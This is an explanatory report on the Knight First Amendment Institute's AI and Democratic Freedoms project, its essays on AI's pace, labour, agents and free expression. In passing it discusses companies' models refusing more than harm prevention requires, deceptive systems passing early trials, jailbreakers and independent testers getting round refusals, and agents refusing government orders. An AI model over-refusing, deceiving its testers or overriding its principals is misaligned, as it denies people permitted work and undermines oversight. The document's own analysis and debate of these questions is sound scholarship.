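# The Knight First Amendment Institute's AI and Democratic Freedoms Project

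## What was the AI and Democratic Freedoms project, and where did free expression come in?

Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms is a research project of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, an organisation that works to defend freedom of speech and of the press in the digital age. The project studies how advanced AI may harm democratic freedoms and how people might use it to strengthen them. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University and the Institute's Senior AI Advisor, shaped the project with Katy Glenn Bass, the Institute's research director. They chose the papers, brought the authors together for a closed workshop in November 2024 and held a public symposium in April 2025. The essays began to appear that month, and the Institute was still publishing on the theme in 2026.

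The Knight First Amendment Institute uses "democratic freedoms" to mean at least the civil and political liberties that democracies protect, such as free speech and the vote, and a basic right to stable and working democratic institutions. Including institutions broadens the subject to matters that a free-speech organisation might otherwise leave to others, such as mass job losses or attacks on computer networks.

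Most of the essays concern AI built on language models. A language model is a statistical model of text that developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. It can answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that pursues a goal through a long series of actions and adjusts its plan as it goes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button for the user as typical actions. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. Developers do this by training the raw model further and rewarding the answers they want, including refusals of certain requests, which raise questions of free expression.

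### What the organisers feared

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2024 call for abstracts, the organisers started from the view that democratic freedoms were already in deep trouble around the world, and asked what advanced AI would add.

The organisers' first worry was about information. People already face misinformation and "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made filler, and many will turn to AI assistants to sort it for them. If millions of citizens follow public affairs through the same few assistants, one fault, or one owner with an agenda, affects all of them at once. The organisers called these assistants "single points of potentially critical failure and control".

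The organisers also worried about economic power. Advanced AI needs vast computing resources, and the companies that own those resources may grow too strong for democratic governments to govern. The organisers were also concerned about economic upheaval, and about conflict over resources because of the technology's environmental costs.

Democracies also depend on computer networks. If AI improves attacks on those networks faster than it improves their defence, the institutions that run on them become fragile. The call pointed to a 2024 paper reporting that language-model agents could hack websites on their own, and to a more hopeful essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. The organisers were less tentative about surveillance by states and companies, which they expected AI to keep strengthening.

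The last fear was cultural. AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, could draw lonely users towards extremism in private conversations, and large-scale job loss could leave more people open to extremist ideas.

In their call for papers, the organisers presented their concerns as suspicions and acknowledged that research progress might plateau. They also invited authors to argue that worries about AI's threat to democracy were overblown, either because democracies have their own ways of adjusting to new technology or because the real threats to democracy run deeper than any one invention. Some contributors did so.

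### Sociotechnical AI safety

The organisers called all this sociotechnical AI safety, meaning the study of AI risk that considers a system together with the people and institutions around it, and seeks remedies in both. Lazar had made a similar point in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 piece in *Science* written with the social scientist Alondra Nelson.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about elections correctly almost every time. It would pass a purely technical test of its answers. But if one company supplies that assistant to most of a country's voters, the rare errors all fall in the same direction, and the company can change the answers overnight. Inspecting individual answers would not reveal this. Remedies might include competition between suppliers, civil liability or investigative journalism. The call named all three alongside better testing, with competition listed under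 "market design".

The organisers sorted their questions into four groups:

- **Aims:** what a good society with advanced AI would look like, which freedoms it should secure, and how the public could take part in deciding.
- **Threats:** what AI might do to public debate, to civic association and to civil liberties in the near to middle term, and how researchers could attach more precise probabilities to such harms.
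- **Interventions:** what designers, courts, regulators, journalists and citizens could do.
- **Methods:** how the research field itself should work, including criticism of existing AI safety research.

The organisers chose the project's time horizon deliberately. They wanted work that could "look towards the horizon without becoming obsessed with what lies beyond it", which set the project apart from writing about machines that far exceed human intelligence. The symposium still closed with a panel on such machines.

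### From abstracts to essays

Authors sent abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words by 20 September 2024, and the organisers planned to choose among them by the end of the month. Drafts for the workshop were due on 25 October. The participants met in private on 18 and 19 November to discuss work they had read beforehand. The authors then had the winter to revise, with peer review where time allowed. The organisers expected 12 to 16 papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words, from law, philosophy, computer science and the social sciences. The fee was $6,000 per paper, which co-authors shared.

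The public symposium took place on 10 and 11 April 2025 at Columbia and online, with Columbia's engineering school as co-sponsor. Sobieski (2025) circulated the programme, which listed seven panels, to a civic technology mailing list. The first panel, on regulation, started from the premise that democracies had almost agreed on how to regulate narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, when ChatGPT arrived and general-purpose systems took over the debate. The other panels that day covered the democratic and economic effects of AI agents, the evaluation and design of safe AI, and AI as an aid to democratic deliberation. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University gave the day's keynote. The second day's panels covered the digital public sphere, then freedom of expression and democratic backsliding, and finally "transformative AI", meaning systems that would change society far more than those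 of 2025. Erica Chenoweth of Harvard University gave the second keynote.

The organisers had planned to start publishing the final papers at the time of the symposium, but most came out well after it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which collects its work on AI, lists nine essays but omits two that belong to the project. One is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), probably the best known of the project's essays. Arvind Narayanan was on the project's list of confirmed participants, and the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, describes the essay as a paper for the Institute. The other is *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), on generative AI and elections. Simon and Altay thank Lazar and Glenn Bass for inviting them to join the initiative.

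It is unclear whether the newest essay, *AI as Social Technology* by Farrell and Shalizi (2026), was commissioned for the project. Farrell had already written for the project with Hahrie Han, another political scientist. Their paper, *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025), examines the unstated assumptions about democracy in research on AI. The 2026 essay cites that paper and has the same publisher. But Farrell and Shalizi thank audiences at an Italian political science conference, New York University and the University of Florida, and do not mention the project's workshop, so it is safer to treat their essay as a sequel than as one of the commissioned papers.

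| Essay | Authors | Date | Thesis in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Will Remain for People to Do?* | Daniel Susskind | 7 April 2025 | Some paid work would remain for people even if machines did every task better |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor | 15 April 2025 | AI belongs with electricity and the internet, and is no separate species |
| *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* | Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues | 23 June 2025 | Tests should catch harms that build up over repeated exchanges |
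| *Don't Panic (Yet)* | Simon and Altay | 2025 | Commentators overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Feng, McDonald and Zhang | 28 July 2025 | Developers can choose how independently an agent acts, whatever its abilities |
| *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* | MH Tessler and colleagues | 1 August 2025 | Language models could help people who disagree find common ground |
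| *AI and Democratic Publics* | Farrell and Han | August 2025 | Debates about AI and democracy need to bring politics back in |
| *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* | Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | by May 2026 | Agents could strain or support democracy, so institutions need rebuilding now |
| *The AI Power Disparity Index* | Rachel Kim and colleagues | by May 2026 | A composite index could track who has power to shape AI |
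| *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* | Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang | by May 2026 | Accountable governance must treat AI as part of a social system |
| *AI as Social Technology* | Farrell and Shalizi | 11 May 2026 | Language models resemble markets and bureaucracies more than minds |

Some of the project's authors work in the AI industry. Tessler and most of his co-authors are at Google DeepMind, and the team behind the essay on interaction harms includes staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. They brought technical knowledge that few law or philosophy departments have, but some of the proposals also come from people whose employers would be subject to them.

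### The free-expression question

The Institute first approached AI through free expression. In February 2024 it held a one-day symposium, *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse*, amid predictions that generative AI would bring a flood of disinformation and threaten free elections. Panel 6 of the April 2025 symposium considered a different danger, from what companies stop models from producing and what governments do to the people who study the models.

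According to the panel description in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* programme, as language models become part of how people find and exchange information, alignment techniques that protect a company from lawsuits and public embarrassment also affect what its users can express. A novelist may want a convincing scene about a poisoning, or a voter may want a savage satire of a candidate. The company loses almost nothing if the model refuses, but it may lose a great deal if the model complies and the text ends up in a court case or a newspaper. So a cautious company will refuse more than its users would wish, and more than preventing harm requires.

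The organisers counted "jailbreakers" among the users with an interest at stake. Jailbreakers word their requests to get round a model's restrictions. Companies tend to regard this as misuse, and sometimes it is, but it also lets outsiders discover what a company has blocked.

How much a chatbot's refusal limits speech depends on how many real alternatives people have, which leads back to the fear of single points of control. The novelist can still write the scene unaided or try another company's model, and with a dozen competing assistants, one company's caution is a nuisance. But if most people search, read and write through two or three assistants with similar rules, those rules, which no legislature has voted on, begin to work like a general limit on public speech.

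The First Amendment offers users little help here because it restrains the government but leaves private companies free to set their own rules. A legislature could tell companies by law what their models must or must not say, but that would put the state in charge of the same bottleneck. A January 2025 *Guardian* report, which Farrell and Shalizi cite, gives an idea of the result. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek performed well until the testers raised Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. The panel therefore had to ask how to protect expression from both private and state control, when a remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

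The organisers also wrote that researchers on AI risk faced "unprecedented political intervention into the content and methods" of their work, at a time of rising authoritarianism. This is a free-speech problem because it affects what scholars may study and publish. It also makes the problem with the companies harder to solve, since the public learns how models filter speech largely from independent research. If officials decide which risks researchers may examine, fewer people will be able to notice that filtering. Companies can have a similar effect by withholding data. Simon and Altay complain that independent researchers' access to data from platforms and AI companies is shrinking or does not exist.

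None of the eleven essays is mainly about panel 6's question. Simon and Altay touch on it when they warn that alarm about AI and elections could lead governments to pass sweeping rules against misinformation, which could stifle legitimate political argument and dissent. They add that governments are an awkward choice to police the truth, since the US Department of Defense has itself explored creating fake online personas. They cite briefs from a policy centre on the chilling effect, but give no example of an AI rule that has silenced anyone. They also concede that overreacting to AI's risks may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

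Separately from the project, the Knight First Amendment Institute has advocated positions of its own, which are not findings of the essay series. It has published an argument by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for legal and technical "safe harbors" for people who test AI systems independently. A legal safe harbor protects good-faith testers from being sued, and a technical one keeps the company from closing their accounts. Testers need both because their work often involves things a company's terms of use forbid, such as getting around a model's refusals. Nadine Farid Johnson, writing for the Institute, has also supported independent researchers and drawn attention to a proposal for coordinated reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI. California requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative AI, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, has tried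 to block the law. The Institute urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to reject that attempt, arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

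## How fast will AI change society, and does it call for exceptional measures?

In their essay for the project, Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades and that governments can handle its risks without drastic measures. They call this view "AI as normal technology".

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and to urge people to treat it as something they can and should control. The phrase does not imply that AI's effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue against the view of AI as a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human. They call their forecast a median outcome but attach no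 probabilities to it.

### From invention to everyday use

The argument about speed depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion, because a laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the first. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of a product's use through society, which may require new laws, habits or kinds of firm. Narayanan and Kapoor have since split diffusion into early adoption and a slower stage of adaptation. In their software example, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and adaptation comes when software is tailored closely to each person.

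Their main historical case is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they rebuilt the whole layout of the factory around the production line, which meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how firms hired and trained them. Firms could learn this only by experiment, industry by industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course.

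Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting the illness from its treatment.

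Even where little is at stake, the number of people who use AI can overstate how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The estimated rise in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% for each hour of use.

### Capability, power and risk

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The usual fear is that more capable systems will gain power and that humans will lose control as a result. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure a powerful system will be benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep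 systems from gaining power. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, make its actions reversible and give it only the access its task requires.

They also doubt that AI can become much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

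They expect companies to take most of the responsibility for preventing accidents, because unreliable products lose money, and regulators to fill the gaps. They see arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety, as an old problem that regulators have solved in steamboats, meatpacking and aviation by making companies bear the cost of harm. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They admit that regulators have not solved the problem in social media, partly because it is so hard to trace a social harm to a particular feed. They also leave military AI out of the analysis, which is a large omission in an argument that arms races are manageable.

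Misuse is harder to stop inside the model, because harm depends on context the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a scammer. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences on the recipient's side, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled the question. Research might likewise show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero. They argue that a system that takes orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. A deceptive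 system might pass those early trials, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

### Resilience or restriction

The policy that follows is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals fall into four groups:

- Protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
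- Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, bring technical experts into government and improve public understanding of AI.
- Set up early-warning systems, require companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and researchers, and encourage defenders to adopt AI.
- Promote competition, including through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and divide oversight among several regulators.

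They think the first three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They also want policy to spread AI's benefits, for instance by clarifying liability law and by taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training them keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which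 legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

### Objections and replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a response to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Scott Alexander and his co-authors argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use ChatGPT immediately, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

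They also say that AI can matter without spreading widely. In their scenario the important users are governments, armed forces and above all the AI companies, which face little regulation and know their own products. If AI speeds up AI research at these companies, the result could be recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each system helps to build a better one. These systems could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, including red tape. Self-driving cars took two decades, while a teenager learns to drive in months. They attribute the delay to the amount of data AI needs, which researchers may reduce.

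Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most will ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the 76% figure, but the surveys probably measured different things, and neither figure shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

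On self-improvement, they answer that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

Much of the argument then depends on whether a very capable system could talk its way past human institutions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion and forecasting matter. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute's trend line closes that gap by mid-2027. The post also cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information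 about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debate. Neither result strictly refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote about trained forecasters and about persuading people to harm their own interests. But if models may reach the supposed ceiling on forecasting in about a year, it is a weak limit.

The post's other evidence is more damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They say that machines dominate chess because it rewards speed, and that few real tasks do. The post's author counters with protein structure prediction, where humans plateaued at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and with mathematical proof, where AI now solves problems that people had worked on for years. Slow reactions were not why people fell behind in either field. The author also rejects the asteroid comparison, because the danger from AI depends on billions of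 future choices about how to use it. That makes it more like the risk of nuclear war, which no single measurement can determine.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI. Such a system would seem to think as generally as a person does, and the post's author doubts that anyone would call it normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point in their guide, saying that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. But a new title would not settle the matter, because their theory depends on people keeping real control, and an executive who defers to a machine on every large question has only formal control.

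The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but rejected their view of the dangers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

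They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. An executive order that banned open-weight models as a precaution would do all three. They argue that such controls tend to grow because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors can track, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A government serious about containment would have to keep expanding its controls. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now relies on encryption.

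Kapoor and Narayanan would have experts use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and would extend rewards for reporting software flaws beyond technology companies. To guard against engineered diseases, governments would improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology and track access to dangerous materials. But these measures need legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that the US federal government is bad at these things. They allow that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and a few months' delay is more useful when a government is worse at preparing.

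### The evidence of late 2026

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

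This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's belief, repeated in their guide, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. It counts less against their original forecast of a gradual increase in automated AI research, since a doubling is fast but not a sudden break. It offers little evidence about how AI spreads through the wider economy. It does support one claim by Alexander and co-authors, that AI companies adopt AI quickly and with large effects.

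Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, with AI used heavily, progress limited by something else, and people spending their time on direction and control. But the October report is hard to reconcile with The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), which said that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

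OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what those people use AI for and for how long. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) gives a partial answer for one profession. Nearly half of the 637 British and American scientists surveyed used AI every day, and the average saving was almost seven hours a week. That is well beyond the light use of 2024. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Ideas had become easier to produce, but experiments had not become easier to run, which is the kind of external limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

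### What work would remain

In *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, the economist Daniel Susskind supposes that machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor resist. He thinks some paid work would still be left, for three reasons.

One is comparative advantage. Even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer, he should still play football, because he would give up so much for every hour of knitting. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook one meal. The machine gives up five contracts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to let the person cook.

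The same calculation shows how weak the protection is. A meal that takes a person an hour to cook takes the machine three minutes, so nobody will pay a person more for that hour than three minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the person's hourly wage cannot exceed 50 cents. Susskind acknowledges this, and wages fall to zero in some of his earlier models.

People may also prefer that a human does the work. They admire a painting partly because a person made it, and chess has flourished even though computers play it far better than people do. A dying patient may want someone who can feel their distress as well as recognise it. This preference could preserve a good deal of work in art, sport and care, but tastes change, and few patients would insist on a human diagnosis if a machine's were much better.

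Finally, some people believe that a human should make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison, because only a human can answer for them. Susskind thinks this reason can hold however much the technology improves, as long as it doesn't depend on results. But the argument that human judges explain their decisions better would no longer hold once machines explained theirs better.

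Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They also expect new tasks to appear as old ones disappear. Susskind warns that optimistic economic models are very sensitive to that assumption, since wages hold up only if the economy keeps creating tasks at which people have the comparative advantage. He also notes that human-machine partnerships had no future in chess. If AI becomes better at checking AI, the jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee are also at risk, except where people want a human in charge for its own sake. Lazar and Cuéllar, in their essay on agents, also forecast job losses.

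### Language models as summaries

Farrell's keynote *Understanding AI as a social technology* began with the dispute between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi want to move away from arguments about the timetable and ask instead how AI fits among the older systems that let large societies process information.

Farrell and Shalizi build on Herbert Simon, the political scientist and AI pioneer, who held that people settle for good-enough choices because the world is too complex for their limited minds. Institutions help by simplifying. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and a census sorts millions of lives into a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries coarse-grainings. A language model is another, drawn from an enormous body of text and able to answer questions. Its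 user is in effect dealing with the people who wrote that text, though it feels like using a machine.

Every summary leaves something out, and the loss usually affects some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to raise the batch to a better grade, and they profited at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system had robbed them.

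Developers train language models to do well on average, so people whose circumstances are rare or barely appear in the training text are likely to lose out. An agency that uses a model to summarize public comments will get a good account of the common opinions, but may miss the one letter describing a problem no official had thought of, which could be the most useful.

Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to help bureaucracies, for instance by translating between the jargons of different armed services, but they deny that it can replace bureaucracies. Agencies carry out orders, but they also have to choose between goals that no common scale can measure. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. Officials at every level make such compromises and revise the goals as they go. Enthusiasts overlook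 this when they imagine an agency as a machine for carrying out orders, with human staff as the faulty part. An algorithm can maximise a score, but somebody must first make the political decision of how much each goal counts.

Farrell and Shalizi use the example of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's 2025 project to cut the federal government. Someone close to the project told one of them that dismissing expert staff would not endanger national security, because AI would match human abilities in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Farrell and Shalizi say that such beliefs were only one cause of the cuts. The episode shows how a forecast can do harm when officials act on it early. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do in an agency that introduced it carefully.

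People who see models as agents have a good answer to part of this, which is that human officials also work from crude summaries and muddle through when goals conflict. If there is no best answer, a machine only has to do as well as they do. The AI Futures Project's point about data also applies, since a system that could learn from a handful of examples, as people can, should handle unusual cases better. AI's new mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with Farrell and Shalizi's claim that statistical models do badly with anything really novel. Their view that the descendants of today's models will keep missing rare cases is a prediction about engineering, and it could prove wrong. Their political argument is stronger, because however capable the agent is, someone still has to decide whether the money goes to stimulus or relief, and citizens will want to be able to vote that person out.

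## Could AI agents and AI mediators strengthen democracy or weaken it?

Citizens can vote an official out only while elections, courts and public debate still work. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) ask how AI agents would affect democracies that are already weak. They cite a count showing that 2.3 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion in 2016. Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

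Their method, which they call anticipatory ethics, is to look for features of a technology that make a particular harm or benefit more likely. They don't add these up into a forecast of whether agents will be good or bad for democracy overall. This avoids a prediction that nobody could defend, but it leaves the reader with a list of dangers and little idea which matters most. They admit that such work tends to exaggerate, citing early warnings that AI-generated content would bring down democracies.

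The agents they have in mind can do a wide range of computer tasks as well as a competent or expert person. These agents have high task-autonomy, meaning they can finish a given task without supervision, but limited role-autonomy, the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing the tasks. A research agent can search the web for an hour and write a report, but somebody has to ask for it. Agents like this could still eliminate the many jobs that involve little choice of tasks.

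### Old strains

Lazar and Cuéllar expect agents to worsen four existing problems, starting with economic inequality, which research links closely to democratic decline. Voters who are falling behind economically have less reason to protect the status quo, including its freedoms. After US manufacturing moved to China in the early 2000s, employment took more than a decade to recover, and the new jobs were generally worse. Lazar and Cuéllar think the resulting anger helped leaders with authoritarian leanings, and they fear that agents will provoke similar anger among office workers.

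Online debate is also vulnerable to AI agents. People can expose a crude bot with a trick question, but an agent can post a falsehood, argue for it and supply further sources. If people can't tell whether they are arguing with a person, many will stop debating online.

On corporate power, Lazar and Cuéllar argue that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta could easily double or triple their revenues if agents did enough of the work people are now paid to do. They compare the companies' combined 2024 revenue of about $2.06 trillion with the more than $12.5 trillion that US employers pay each year in wages and salaries. If all the new revenue came from US wages, doubling would take about a sixth of that total and tripling about a third. The companies could collect that much only by charging close to what the workers used to earn. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of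 running the agents, and most of the savings would go to the businesses that use them and to those businesses' customers. Lazar and Cuéllar rely on such competition later in the essay, when they explain how agents could help citizens, so the two parts of their argument are in tension.

They also worry about how much control companies could have over users, regardless of revenue. A platform now sets the rules on its own site. If one company's agent handles a person's searches, purchases and messages, that company can set rules for nearly everything the person does online.

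The last strain is "autocratic legalism", in which elected leaders use lawful means to take over courts and weaken the press and universities. Viktor Orbán's Hungary is the main example. Governments already collect more records and recordings than their officials can examine. An AI agent could search all of this material, identify a dissident and act on what it found.

### Companions, attacks and obedient officials

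AI would make possible some threats that used to need too much human labour. Advertising and propaganda mostly fail to change people's minds, but a trusted friend has more influence. Until now, a manipulator had to spend months winning each target's trust. With an AI companion, the manipulator could begin a friendship and let the AI maintain it, or have the AI pose as a person from the start. A manipulator could also gain control of a companion that the user knows is an AI, perhaps by buying the company that runs it. Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well this would work, and that realistic experiments might be unethical.

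Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that chatbots would be good at changing people's political views. Even long-term romantic partners seldom argue each other into new ones. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them, and it is hard to see why a chatbot would be more persuasive than a partner. Simon and Altay also expect AI companies' security to keep hostile outsiders out of their systems.

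The comparison with couples is less reassuring than it looks, because partners who already agree have little to persuade each other of, and few people marry in order to change a vote. The owner of an AI companion could pursue one political aim with millions of users and would need to persuade only a small share of them. Computer security also does not stop someone from buying the company. Simon and Altay acknowledge that they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies.

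Agents that write good code can also help attack the computer systems that hold private records, carry payments or run elections. Lazar and Cuéllar do not predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Even if professional defenders gain more, the many organisations that neglect their security will remain easy targets.

They also fear a perfectly obedient bureaucracy. The officials who carry out a president's orders today can question or refuse them. If agents ran much of the administration or the armed forces, a leader could wear the state "like an exoskeleton". Developers could build agents that refuse some orders, but software would then determine whether an elected government's orders were carried out. A leader who wants obedience may put up with an administration that works badly, so the danger remains even if Farrell and Shalizi are right that AI cannot replace bureaucracies.

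### Agents on the citizen's side

Lazar and Cuéllar also describe three kinds of agent that would work for citizens. "Cognitive prosthetics" would help people work out their long-term goals or act on them. One could choose what its user reads online, a job now done by platforms that profit from attention. "Shields" would warn their users of manipulation, hide their digital traces and guard against cyberattacks. "Advocates" would advise someone whom a rich opponent is trying to silence with lawsuits, or help an association consult millions of members and bargain for them.

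They would not let agents do everything. A minority left out of a meeting is still excluded if an agent speaks for it. Citizens who argue directly may come to take each other's interests seriously, and a calculation based on their existing preferences skips that step. Binding decisions need a procedure simple enough for the losers to check. Anyone can follow a count of ballots, but publishing an AI model's parameters would not let ordinary citizens follow its reasoning.

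Most of their recommendations concern institutions. They put repairing courts, parliaments, parties, public-service media and civic associations ahead of any technical fix. They want lawmakers to decide which tasks people may hand to an agent, because it would be dangerous to assume that an agent may do whatever a human representative may. They want immediate laws to limit democracies' own use of agents for surveillance. They would also require companies that make AI companions to prove that their products neither manipulate users nor harm them psychologically. They want governments and private funders to pay for agents that defend democracy.

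### Who gets the strongest models

The helpful roles depend on citizens and civic groups being able to obtain capable agents. In 2025 Lazar and Cuéllar thought such agents were becoming easier to obtain, because many companies could train leading models and the cost of running them was falling fast. They contrasted this with the early days of computing, when engineers vetted every program. But they said the benefits would come only if democratic states gave enough support to open and decentralised access.

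Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge that Nvidia dominates the supply of chips for training models, and that a few firms will probably keep near-monopolies at the most basic stages of chip-making. They also acknowledge that an agent may perform better when its owner pays for more computing, which favours the rich. They point out that democratic governments could reform the chip market and invest in models that support democratic freedoms.

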